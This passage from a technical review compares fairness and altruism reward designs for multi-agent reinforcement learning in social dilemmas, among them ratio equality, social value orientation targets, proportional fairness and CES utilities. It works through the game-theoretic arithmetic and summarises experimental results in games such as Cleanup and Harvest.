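The score depends only on how the players divide the total, so payoffs of 2 each, 3 each and 100 each all score 1. An agent can raise it by helping the poorer player or by harming the richer one. (All payoffs in these games are positive. Zero and negative payoffs cause separate problems.)

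### Matching the other player's move

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 becomes the following effective game for an agent trained on the score alone:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 | 0.4 |
| **D** | 0.4 | 1 |

Greed is −0.6 and fear is 0.6. The agent does best by matching its partner's move, and it is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It should cooperate if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above 1/2, and defect if it thinks the probability is below 1/2.

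Two players who make the same move in a symmetric game receive the same payoff, so this reward turns any symmetric game with positive payoffs into a matching game, in which the agent does best when both players make the same move. The Stag Hunt has the same T and S as the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the two games are identical to this agent. When the players make different moves, the agent's reward is 0.4 in those two games and 0.57 in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

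Swapping the names of the two actions leaves the effective game unchanged, so the reward does not favour cooperation. Two egalitarian learners should therefore end in mutual defection as often as in mutual cooperation. Tennant and colleagues found that such pairs ended in mutual defection in 50% of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 48% in the Stag Hunt and 40% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. With 100 runs per game, the observed rate would typically fall within about five points of a true rate of 50%, so only the last figure is a little low. If the other half of the pairs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average combined payoff is 5 points a round, compared with 6 for two utilitarian agents and 4 for two selfish ones.

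Against a partner who always defects, the agent scores 1 by defecting and 0.4 by cooperating, so it should learn to defect. Tennant and colleagues confirmed this in tests against partners with fixed strategies. A utilitarian agent in the same position let the defector exploit it in every run. Tit for tat copies the agent's previous move, so the agent can earn a perfect score against it by always cooperating or always defecting. Half the runs against this partner ended in mutual defection. Against a partner who moves at random, either action earns 0.7 on average, and the agent learned to play randomly too.

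The agent's defence against exploitation can lower both players' payoffs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteering against a defector gives the agent 2 and the partner 5, while defecting gives them 1 each. The unequal outcome scores 0.57 and the equal one scores 1, so the egalitarian agent defected in every run. This illustrates the philosophical levelling-down objection to equality, which is that a change can make things more equal by leaving some people worse off and nobody better off.

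The score is also hard to learn from. While both players explore at random, either action earns 0.7 on average, and the rewards differ only once the partner becomes predictable. Even when the partner always cooperated, some runs had not settled after 10,000 rounds. After 50,000 rounds, the egalitarian agent cooperated with such partners in every run. When Tennant and colleagues replaced the long exploration phase with a constant 5% rate of random moves, pairs of egalitarian agents ended up in each of the four possible combinations of moves about a quarter of the time, so about half of the runs ended with unequal payoffs even though both agents were rewarded only for equality.

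A small extra reward for cooperating would break the tie between the two equal outcomes. Tennant and colleagues gave one agent β times the equality score, plus 1 − β whenever it cooperated. Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this agent gets 1 − 0.6β by cooperating and β by defecting, so it should defect only if β is above 0.625. At β = 0.5 it cooperated unconditionally, and selfish learners exploited it. In the experiments, it defected against defectors only when β exceeded 0.8, and at those values it behaved like a purely egalitarian agent. The threshold was probably higher than 0.625 because the agent first learns against a partner who is still moving at random, and against such a partner cooperating earns more at any β below 1.

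### A target angle

Social psychologists call the way a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others their Social Value Orientation (SVO). They plot the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the average payoff of the others on the vertical axis, and express the preference as an angle. At 0° everything goes to the person, at 45° the split is equal, and at 90° everything goes to others. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives the usual categories, in which people above about 57° are altruistic, those between 22° and 57° are prosocial, those between −12° and 22° are individualistic, and those below −12° are competitive.

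McKee and colleagues turned the angle into a reward. If the agent earns x and the others earn y on average, the agent learns from

x − w · |θ* − arctan(y/x)|

where θ* is the target angle, arctan(y/x) is the observed angle and w is the weight of the penalty. Like the equality score, the angle depends only on the ratio between payoffs. Unlike an agent trained on that score, this agent also keeps its own payoff, so it prefers 3 each to 2 each.

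In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the observed angle is 45° when both players make the same move, 14° when the agent exploits its partner (payoffs of 4 and 1), and 76° when the partner exploits the agent. With a target of 45°, mutual cooperation has no penalty and gives the agent a reward of 3. Defecting against a cooperator misses the target by 31°, or 0.54 radians, and gives 4 − 0.54w. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore gives the higher reward once w exceeds 1/0.54, or about 1.85 per radian. Against a defector, the agent gets 2 by defecting and 1 − 0.54w by cooperating. Increasing w widens this gap, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any weight.

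With a target of 90°, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both 45° from the target, exploiting the partner is 76° from it, and being exploited is 14° from it. Switching from defection to cooperation therefore brings the agent 31° closer to its target whatever the partner does. As a result, when the weight is above 1.85, cooperation is dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

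The same calculation for other targets gives the weights in this table.

| Target angle | Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Weight needed to cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | no weight is enough | no weight is enough |
| 30° | 60 | no weight is enough |
| 45° | 1.85 | no weight is enough |
| 60° | 1.85 | no weight is enough |
| 67.5° | 1.85 | 4.08 |
| 75° | 1.85 | 1.97 |
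| 90° | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The penalty encourages cooperation with a defector only if the target angle is closer to 76° than to 45°, or above about 60.5°. This reward therefore removes fear only for agents that would count as altruists by the standards used for people.

### What happens at the ends of the scale

The formula makes an agent with a target of 0° spiteful, although such an agent is usually described as selfish. Any payoff to others moves the observed angle away from 0°, so the agent loses reward when they do well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its greed and fear are both 1 + 0.54w, compared with 1 for a selfish agent.

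An agent with a target of 90° can increase its reward by wasting its own payoff. Suppose w is 1.85 and both players have 1 point. The agent's reward is 1 − 1.85 × 0.79 = −0.45. If it threw its point away, the observed angle would become 90° and its reward would rise to 0, even though the other player would gain nothing. An agent with a linear altruism weight below 1 would never do this.

Results from SocialJax fit both observations. Guo and colleagues trained agents with this reward at five target angles, after choosing the weight that worked best at 90°. The table compares these agents' returns in six of the nine games with those of agents trained on their own payoff or the group's.

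| Game | Own payoff | 0° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | Group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 12 | 160 | 162 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 80 | 68 | 238 | 255 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 | 292 | 321 | 401 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 104 | 105 | 107 | 228 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 23 | 24 | 35 | 53 | 227 |

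Agents with a target of 0° did much worse than ordinary selfish agents in Coins, the Arena game and Mushrooms, where some mushrooms reward the whole group. A target of 45° did not help in Harvest or Gift Refinement. Guo and colleagues found that fear motivates defection in both games, and a 45° target does not remove that fear. However, a 45° target was enough in Coins, which also involves fear.

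Of the five target angles, 90° gave the highest return in all nine games, but its return was well below that of the group reward in Harvest and Gift Refinement. In the Harvest games, Guo and colleagues saw altruistic agents leave apples for others, which made harvesting less efficient, and in extreme cases agents picked no apples. In the Arena game, every target did worse than the plain selfish reward, which Guo and colleagues do not explain.

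### Two rewards with the same name

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* points out that most SVO models are weighted sums. In these models the reward is

cos θ · x + sin θ · y

and the angle sets the relative value of the two payoffs. There is no target to hit, and more for either player is always better (for angles between 0° and 90°). This is the linear altruism weight in another notation, with a/(1 − a) = tan θ. The threshold of a = 1/3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to 26.6°.

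The two rewards can therefore give opposite results at the same angle. At 45°, an agent with the weighted sum maximises the total payoff and cooperates even with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an agent with the target angle defects. At 0°, only the weighted sum makes an agent purely selfish. A result about "prosocial agents at 45°" is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the reward formula.

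Researchers also use the angle to describe behaviour. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses how far and how fast a vehicle and a pedestrian have each travelled to compute the angle continuously when they meet on the road. Both terms of the ratio are always positive, so the angle stays between 0° and 90°.

### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues wanted to know whether a group does better when its members have different preferences. They trained populations of 30 agents, running 100 episodes of 1,000 steps in parallel. Each episode used five agents drawn at random, so an agent kept meeting new combinations of partners. They calculated the observed angle from rewards smoothed over time, as Hughes and colleagues did, so that a single apple would not change it too much.

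For each of the games HarvestPatch and Cleanup, they trained 12 uniform populations, with every target at 0° in four of them, 45° in four and 90° in four. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the targets from normal distributions with means between 15° and 75° and standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. They had tuned the penalty weights (0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup) on uniform 90° populations. These weights are not comparable with the 1.85 calculated above, because in these games the penalty recurs at every step while apples arrive only occasionally.

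| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
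| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform 90° populations had by far the highest return and by far the lowest equality. The 45° populations were almost perfectly equal, but their return was only slightly higher than that of the 0° populations. The Prisoner's Dilemma calculation for a 45° target would suggest this combination of equality and low return.

In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° had more than three times the return and twice the equality of the uniform 90° populations, even though McKee and colleagues had tuned the weight for the uniform populations. Populations with a mean or uniform target of 45° or less had almost no return, so their equality scores mean little.

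McKee and colleagues then examined one successful mixed population in each game, both with a mean target of 75°, over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch, and they kept further away from other agents, which prevented several of them from stripping the same patch. In Cleanup, agents cleaned about 1.7 more units of pollution per episode for each extra degree in their target. Agents with higher targets also tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view. Agents in both games were somewhat more selfish than their targets implied, since the angles they observed were generally lower.

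### Why altruists split into givers and takers

If every agent wants the reward to go to others, some agent still has to receive it. According to McKee and colleagues, the uniform 90° populations solved this problem by dividing into two roles. Most agents worked for the group and went without apples, as they preferred, while a few took the apples against their own preference. The two selfless players who can each take or yield a prize face the same difficulty, since each wants the other to take it.

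If k of 30 agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, equality is k/30. The score of 0.29 in HarvestPatch is therefore about as unequal as if nine agents had split all the apples equally, and the 0.41 in Cleanup is about as unequal as if twelve had.

Agents kept these roles whichever others were drawn for an episode, so McKee and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn a general policy. Each agent has learned only one role, but the solution requires both. With nine takers among 30 agents, a random group of five would contain no taker about one time in seven.

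McKee and colleagues attribute the better results of the mixed populations to the diversity of their targets, which gives agents different reasons to act and means they do not need to divide into arbitrary roles. The researchers compared median returns to capture both efficiency and equality. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

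The experiments do not fully separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target, though. An agent with a target of 75° meets it when it earns about 27% as much as the others do on average, whereas an agent with a target of 90° meets it only when it earns nothing. A population with a mean of 75° might therefore share more evenly even if all its members were identical, but McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75° to test this. They trained both mixed and uniform populations only at a mean of 45°. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations at that mean earned 764 and the uniform ones 666, but the mixed populations' returns had a standard deviation of 236. Among mixed populations with a high mean, a wider spread of targets was associated with higher median returns in HarvestPatch, but there was no significant effect in Cleanup.

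*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) treats a division of labour into fixed roles as a solution to the dilemma. In its method, RESVO, agents develop their own orientations and settle into stable roles. The paper concedes that fixed roles may be unfair, because some agents receive lower game payoffs than others, and that changing roles may be more robust when the task changes. Whether the split in Cleanup is a failure depends partly on whether a full-time cleaner gets a share of the apples, as it did under the reward exchange that Willis and colleagues studied.

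The problem also occurs with the weighted-sum version of SVO. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues added such a term to the agent's own payoff in Clean Up, and the groups split into eaters and cleaners, whether agents saw one another's true rewards or estimated them. The split was milder when agents used the estimates to weight each action in the policy update and left the reward unchanged. The poorest agent earned 84 with this method, but the two poorest still did most of the cleaning.

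Mohamed and colleagues also tried to make agents take turns. In Escape Room, where three of five agents must lose reward to let the others out, they gave agents a record of everyone's estimated rewards in past episodes and discounted the gains of those who had received more than others. The agents shared the losses more widely, but the group's total reward was only about a quarter of the best possible, because the agents received no signal showing whose turn it was.

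### Mixed orientations and unfamiliar partners

Agents in mixed populations might be better training partners if they learn more general policies. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested this idea using the weighted sum in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Their two-player games are grid-world versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players collect green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection, and the proportions they hold when they meet determine the payoffs.

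For each game, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The higher an agent's angle, the larger its share of green tokens. Four selfish agents trained for comparison all behaved alike. Similarly, in a five-player game with mushrooms, agents with low angles ate the mushrooms that rewarded only themselves, and some ate ones that destroyed others' food.

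Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish learner against them. They tested the learner with unfamiliar partners, such as tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent in each test to 1 for the best.

| Game | Learner trained with mixed orientations | Learner trained with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
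| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Training with diverse partners gave the learner a small advantage in the Stag Hunt. Because it had met both cooperators and defectors, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and usually defect against defectors, whereas a learner trained only with selfish agents always defected. In Chicken, it also learned to respond to its partner, but it scored lower than the selfish-trained learner because most of the test partners tended to defect, and the selfish-trained learner did better against them.

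In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner defected against everyone. The payoffs in this version are T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, so under the weighted-sum reward, cooperation becomes dominant at angles above 33.7°. The agents at 60° and 75° should therefore cooperate unconditionally and the other two should defect unconditionally, which is what Madhushani and colleagues observed. None of these agents rewarded cooperation or punished defection, so a selfish learner does best by defecting against all of them.

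## Objectives that blend total payoff with equality

An agent rewarded only for equality is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and one rewarded with the total payoff ignores how the players divide it. Two simple objectives, the lowest payoff and the product of the players' payoffs, depend on both the size of the payoffs and their division. The table compares them with the sum and with payoff-ratio equality in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1.

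| Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum | Payoff-ratio equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| One defects (4, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both defect (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

All four objectives are highest at mutual cooperation, although ratio equality is just as high at mutual defection. The objectives differ in how they rank mutual defection against the outcome where only one player cooperates. If one player switches from mutual defection to cooperation, its payoff falls from 2 to 1 and its partner's rises from 2 to 4. The sum rises from 4 to 5, the product stays at 4, and the minimum falls from 2 to 1. Against a partner who always defects, an agent rewarded with the sum therefore cooperates, an agent rewarded with the product is indifferent, and an agent rewarded with the minimum defects.

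The objectives also rank outcomes differently when exploitation becomes more profitable. If T rises from 4 to 6, the sum is higher for one-sided defection than for mutual cooperation. The product is still higher for mutual cooperation (9 against 6) and stays higher until T reaches 9. The minimum is higher for mutual cooperation however large T becomes.

Learners that begin with random play should still reach mutual cooperation under any of the first three objectives. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, either action has a 1/2 chance of leading to a one-sided outcome, which scores the same whichever player defects. Otherwise, cooperating gives both players 3 and defecting gives both 2, so any shared objective that is higher for 3 each than for 2 each favours cooperation at the start. Ratio equality is the same for 3 each and 2 each, which is why the egalitarian agents of Tennant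 and colleagues ended in mutual defection about half the time.

The word "egalitarian" is used for two different objectives. Tennant and colleagues use it for ratio equality, while *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses "egalitarian welfare" for the minimum payoff. An agent rewarded with the minimum prefers payoffs of 3 each to 2 each, so it avoids the worst fault of ratio equality, which rates the two outcomes the same. But it is indifferent between payoffs of 3 and 3 and payoffs of 3 and 5, although the second pair gives one player more and the other no less.

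A less extreme objective than the minimum payoff is a weighted sum of the sorted payoffs, with the largest weight on the lowest. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this "generalized Gini" function among the popular fairness measures. With two players and a weight of w on the lower payoff, the function equals the average payoff at w = 1/2 and the minimum at w = 1. In the running example, one-sided defection scores 4 − 3w and mutual defection scores 2, so the two are equal at w = 2/3.

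### One formula from the sum to the minimum

Economists have a formula that moves smoothly between the objectives in the table. For two players with equal weights, it is

((x^q + y^q) / 2)^(1/q)

where the exponent q sets how much inequality lowers the score. They call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function and first used it to describe how far machines can replace workers in production. The next table applies it to the running example.

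| Exponent q | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | What the formula becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | the average payoff |
| 1/2 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 | ranks outcomes by total square-root welfare |
| 0 (as a limit) | 3 | 2 | 2 | the square root of the product |
| −1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | the harmonic mean |
| −∞ (as a limit) | 3 | 1 | 2 | the minimum |

Changing the exponent changes only the value of the unequal outcome, so 3 each always scores higher than 2 each. At exponents above 0, an agent that shares this objective with its partner should cooperate even with a defector, and at exponents below 0 it should defect against one. The product is the boundary case because T × S happens to equal P² in this game. In general, an agent rewarded with the product should cooperate with a defector if TS > P², and a utilitarian agent should do so if T + S > 2P.

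### Proportional fairness

Economists call the product of payoffs Nash welfare. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the payoffs' logarithms, because log(xy) = log x + log y. Engineers call this objective proportional fairness and first used it to share capacity in telecommunications networks.

Under the engineers' definition, an allocation is proportionally fair if no alternative produces percentage changes in the players' payoffs that add up to more than zero. Mutual cooperation is proportionally fair in the running example, where it gives each player 3. Moving to 4 and 1 raises one payoff by 33% and lowers the other by 67%, for a total of −33%. Moving to 2 each lowers both by 33%.

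*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) adopts the product partly because maximising it leaves no way to help someone without harming someone else, and partly because it penalises inequality more gently than the minimum does. According to *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), Mandal and Gan listed natural requirements for a fair objective in multi-agent learning and showed that, among the common candidates, including the minimum and the generalized Gini function, only the product meets them all.

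Proportional fairness is a milder objective than the minimum payoff, but it can still sacrifice much of the total. In the bar problem described earlier, the highest total comes from crowding 132 of the 168 agents into one of the seven nights. An agent that goes on a night with x visitors gets exp(−x/6), whose logarithm is −x/6, so each night adds −x²/6 to the sum of logarithms. That sum is highest with 24 agents on every night. Proportional fairness therefore gives up more than three quarters of the highest total for an equal split, and maximizing the minimum payoff would do the same. The logarithm of a payoff close to zero is a large negative number, so a few agents with almost nothing can outweigh large gains for everyone else.

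### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

A designer can also combine proportional fairness with partial altruism. In the two-player reward that Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, propose, an agent that earns x while its partner earns y receives

log x + b · log y

where b is the value of the partner's logarithm relative to the agent's own. (They write it as α.) At b = 0 the agent is selfish, and at b = 1 both agents share the proportional-fairness objective.

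Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if neither player gains by defecting alone. A cooperator gets (1 + b) log R, and a player who defects against it gets log T + b log S. Cooperation is at least as good when

b ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

The numerator is the proportional gain from defecting and the denominator is the proportional loss to the partner. Xu and colleagues prove that this threshold is never above 1 in a social dilemma with positive payoffs, because 2R > T + S implies R² > TS. In the Stag Hunt it is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium.

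In the running example, the threshold is log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26. For the equivalent reward without logarithms, x + b·y, the threshold is b = 0.5. The logarithmic threshold is lower because the defector's payoff rises by only a third while the partner's falls by two thirds. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the threshold is 0.32 with logarithms and 0.5 without.

The lower threshold may give the impression that logarithms make cooperation easier, but the theorem concerns only greed. Fear in the effective game is

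(1 + b) log P − log S − b log T

which equals 0.69 × (1 − b) in the running example. It is positive for every b below 1, so mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every such weight. By cooperating with a defector, the agent halves its own payoff and doubles its partner's, and these two changes cancel only if the agent gives them equal weight. Without logarithms, greed and fear both disappear at b = 0.5.

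| Weight b | Greed | Fear | Belief needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.69 | never enough |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0.51 | 100% |
| 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.35 | 57% |
| 0.7 | −0.48 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 1 | −0.81 | 0 | any |

At the theorem's threshold, an agent would cooperate only if it were certain that its partner would too. For two learners that start with random play, cooperating earns more than defecting only when b is above about 0.55, which is slightly higher than the linear reward requires. The theorem's threshold is too low for these learners because Xu and colleagues define the required altruism as the smallest b at which one equilibrium is also the best outcome. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level has the same limitation.

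### Turning the objective into a learning rule

In a game with many steps, Xu and colleagues apply the logarithm to each agent's expected return for the whole game, V. A designer therefore has to change the learning rule, rather than just replace the reward at each step as the earlier formulas allow.

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it leads to a higher return than the agent's average action in the same situation. The derivative of log V is 1/V, so the fair version divides each agent's advantage by that agent's expected return from the start of the game. Agent i then learns from

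A₁/V₁ + … + A_N/V_N

with every term except its own multiplied by b. Each term is roughly the percentage by which the action changes one agent's return.

If one agent's expected payoff is 4 and another's is 1, the utilitarian objective gives the same credit for an extra point to either agent. Under proportional fairness with b = 1, a point for the poorer agent counts four times as much as a point for the richer one. The weights adjust during training, so a point for an agent that falls behind counts for more until that agent catches up.

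The calculation requires an estimate of every agent's return, so agents must share information during training. Xu and colleagues gave each agent a critic that predicts its own return, and combined the predictions in two algorithms. Fair MAA2C applies the gradient directly, while Fair MAPPO inserts the fair advantage into PPO's update. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the usual justification for PPO's update does not cover the new objective.

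### Seven agents in Clean Up

Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms in the SocialJax version of Cleanup. Each of the seven agents had its own neural networks and saw an 11-by-11 window around itself. Agents trained with Fair MAPPO on proportional fairness at b = 1 ended up eating about 120 apples per episode in total, while agents trained on the sum of payoffs ate about 40.

All seven agents in the fair group ate similar numbers of apples. In the other group, only two agents learned to harvest, and the rest cleaned the river or did nothing. The Gini coefficient in that group was close to 0.8, where the maximum for seven agents is 6/7 (about 0.86), reached when one agent eats everything.

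No policy can produce a higher total than the one that maximises it, so if agents trained on the sum eat a third as many apples as agents trained on something else, they have failed to learn their own objective. The result is therefore evidence about training and does not show that the best fair policy is more productive than the best utilitarian one. Xu and colleagues similarly explain that, under the sum, each agent earns reward from the others' apples whatever it does, and agents get stuck in specialised roles, much like the lazy agents described earlier. They argue that dividing by expected returns reduces this interference and encourages further exploration when one agent falls behind.

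Comparing the weights supports this explanation. With Fair MAPPO, the group ate the most apples at b = 0.7 and clearly the fewest at b = 1, the value used in the comparison with the sum. The harvest also dropped at b = 0.2, where the agents put too little weight on one another's outcomes to coordinate the cleaning. The Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every weight. Fair MAA2C did best at b = 0.5, but its training was so noisy that Xu and colleagues found the results hard to interpret.

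Partial altruism also beat full altruism in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, which used no logarithms. Xu and colleagues did not test the linear reward at b = 0.7, so their results cannot separate the benefit of fairness from that of keeping a clearer individual signal.

Xu and colleagues also trained their agents very briefly, for 300,000 steps in episodes of 100 steps, whereas Guo and colleagues used 300 million steps and episodes of 1,000. After this longer training, agents rewarded with the sum earned about 0.97 apples per step, compared with 0.4 for Xu and colleagues' utilitarian agents and 1.2 for their fair agents. This comparison is rough because the episode lengths differ. Guo and colleagues' use of one network for all agents in most of their training is unlikely to explain the difference in earnings, because giving each agent its own network hardly changed the learning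 curves.

Xu and colleagues chose short episodes to give an advantage to agents that start near the apples. But new waste starts to appear only after 50 steps in this version of the game, so the agents may also have had less cleaning to do. Xu and colleagues note that seven agents put too little pressure on the orchard to make apples scarce, and they suggest testing larger groups with slower regrowth. They tested only this environment and have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium.

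### A follow-up with convergence guarantees

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these gaps a few months later. It uses a family of objectives called α-fairness, which sums x^(1−α)/(1−α) over the agents, or log x when α = 1. This α does not measure envy. The objective ranks outcomes exactly as the equal-weight CES formula does with q = 1 − α, so it is the sum at α = 0, gives proportional fairness at α = 1, and approaches the minimum as α grows.

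The learning rule divides each agent's advantage by V^α, where V is that agent's expected return. If one agent's expected return is 4 and another's is 1, a point for the poorer agent counts twice as much as one for the richer agent at α = 0.5, four times as much at α = 1 and eight times as much at α = 1.5.

The agents share one objective and update their policies one at a time in random order. Each agent accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made and stays close to its old policy. The paper proves that the shared objective never falls under the exact version of this procedure and that the policies approach Nash equilibria. However, the group may not reach the best outcome. In the running example, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium whenever α is above 1, because one agent switching to cooperation lowers the shared objective.

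Episodes lasted 500 steps, and the utilitarian agents used the same sequential method. In Common Harvest, all groups learned to keep apples growing until the end of the episode, and the fair groups ate slightly more apples and divided them more equally than the utilitarian groups. Higher values of α generally produced more equal results.

In Clean Up, the new algorithms again gave more equal results, but they collected barely more apples than agents trained on the sum of rewards, and the older Fair MAPPO seemed to outperform the new algorithms. The first paper's threefold advantage in apples thus almost disappeared once the agents trained on the sum had a stronger training method and longer episodes.

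Training became unstable for α above 1. At α = 1.5, one of the algorithms had large drops in its Clean Up harvest during training. When the weights of successful agents shrink towards zero, the objective depends almost entirely on the agents that are learning worst, and if those agents do not explore well, every agent receives an erratic signal. Maximizing the minimum return is the extreme case, since only the poorest agent's return affects the reward, and an agent that cannot change that return receives no useful learning signal.

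The guarantees also require positive, bounded rewards and agents that can see the full state of the game. In most social dilemmas, as in real applications, agents see only part of the state.

### Constant-elasticity agents in pairs

Yu Wei and colleagues put the CES formula directly into a learning agent in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper written for a 2022 conference but posted in July 2026. For two players, in the notation used here, the agent's utility is

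((1 − a)·x^q + a·y^q)^(1/q)

where a is the altruism weight and q the exponent. The paper puts "selfishness" 1 − a in front of the agent's own payoff. Like Xu and colleagues, Wei and colleagues apply the formula to returns, though in their case to the discounted rewards that actually follow each step.

With q = 1, the utility is the linear altruistic reward, which is neutral about inequality. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches a weighted product of the two payoffs, x^(1−a)·y^a, which penalises unequal payoffs, so the paper is wrong to describe agents with q = 0 as ignoring inequality. At minus infinity, the formula gives the smaller of the two payoffs. An agent with this reward loses nothing if its partner gains at nobody's expense, although the paper describes it as pursuing completely equal rewards.

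Wei and colleagues searched over settings and chose a = 0.7 for both of their games, with q = 0.2 in Cleanup. With those values, an agent in the running Prisoner's Dilemma gets a utility of 1.58 for exploiting its partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 2.74 for being exploited. Greed is −1.42 and fear is −0.74, so cooperation is dominant, mostly because of altruism. Lowering the exponent q makes being exploited less attractive, and fear becomes positive again once q falls below about −1.22.

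The paper's Cleanup experiment used two agents and a cleaning beam that failed half the time, with ten training runs per method. The baselines were agents rewarded with their own payoff, agents rewarded with the average payoff, and the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. The table gives averages per 1,000-step episode. For two agents, the paper's equality score equals payoff-ratio equality.

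| Reward | Collective return | Equality of returns | Cleaning actions | Equality of cleaning | Return per cleaning action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES utility | 310 | 0.77 | 300 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Average payoff | 180 | 0.06 | 280 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 170 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Own payoff | 120 | 0.34 | 180 | 0 | 0.67 |

The agents rewarded with the average payoff cleaned almost as much as the CES agents, but one agent in each pair did all the cleaning. Their equality score was 0.06, which means the poorer agent got about 3% of the reward. The CES agents scored 0.77, which means the poorer agent got almost 40%.

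Both CES agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs. When agents were rewarded with the average payoff or their own payoff, exactly one agent cleaned regularly in every run. With a normal cleaning beam, both CES agents cleaned regularly in six of ten runs, while the results for the other two rewards did not change. Whether the CES agents shared the work therefore depended partly on how hard cleaning was.

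The game is much milder with two players, as even selfish pairs always included a cleaner. A selfish agent whose partner refuses to clean can still get some apples by cleaning the river itself, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Selfish groups of five or seven usually produce almost nothing.

Wei and colleagues varied altruism and fairness separately. With q fixed at 0.6, raising the altruism weight from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the amount of cleaning. It also made the cleaning more equal at first, but at the highest weights both measures of equality fell sharply. This resembles the split between givers and takers in the selfless populations of McKee and colleagues.

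With the altruism weight fixed at 0.7, lowering the exponent from 1 to −0.2 hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but made both the work and the rewards more equal. In this game, then, altruism mainly determined how much cleaning got done, and fairness determined how the agents divided the work.

The result was different in Harvest, where Wei and colleagues used q = 0.6. They trained each method only once there, so the figures are less reliable.

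| Reward | Collective return | Equality of returns |
|---|---|---|
| CES utility | 720 | 0.96 |
| Average payoff | 580 | 0.88 |
| Own payoff | 490 | 0.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 430 | 0.93 |

The selfish pair was the most equal, because both agents stripped the orchard at the same rate. The baselines' returns peaked early in training, then fell as the agents learned to harvest too fast. The CES agents' returns rose more slowly but did not fall, and they ended near the baselines' peak. In an episode after training, the CES agents collected rewards at a nearly constant rate, while the others ran out of apples.

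Increasing altruism removed the decline in Harvest, but increasing fairness had little effect. In groups of five with an altruism weight of 0.7, lowering the exponent from 1 to −1 to increase fairness made no significant difference. Lowering it to −10 helped, but not enough to stop the decline. Overharvesting in this game hurts everyone equally, so a preference for equality gives agents little reason to harvest less.

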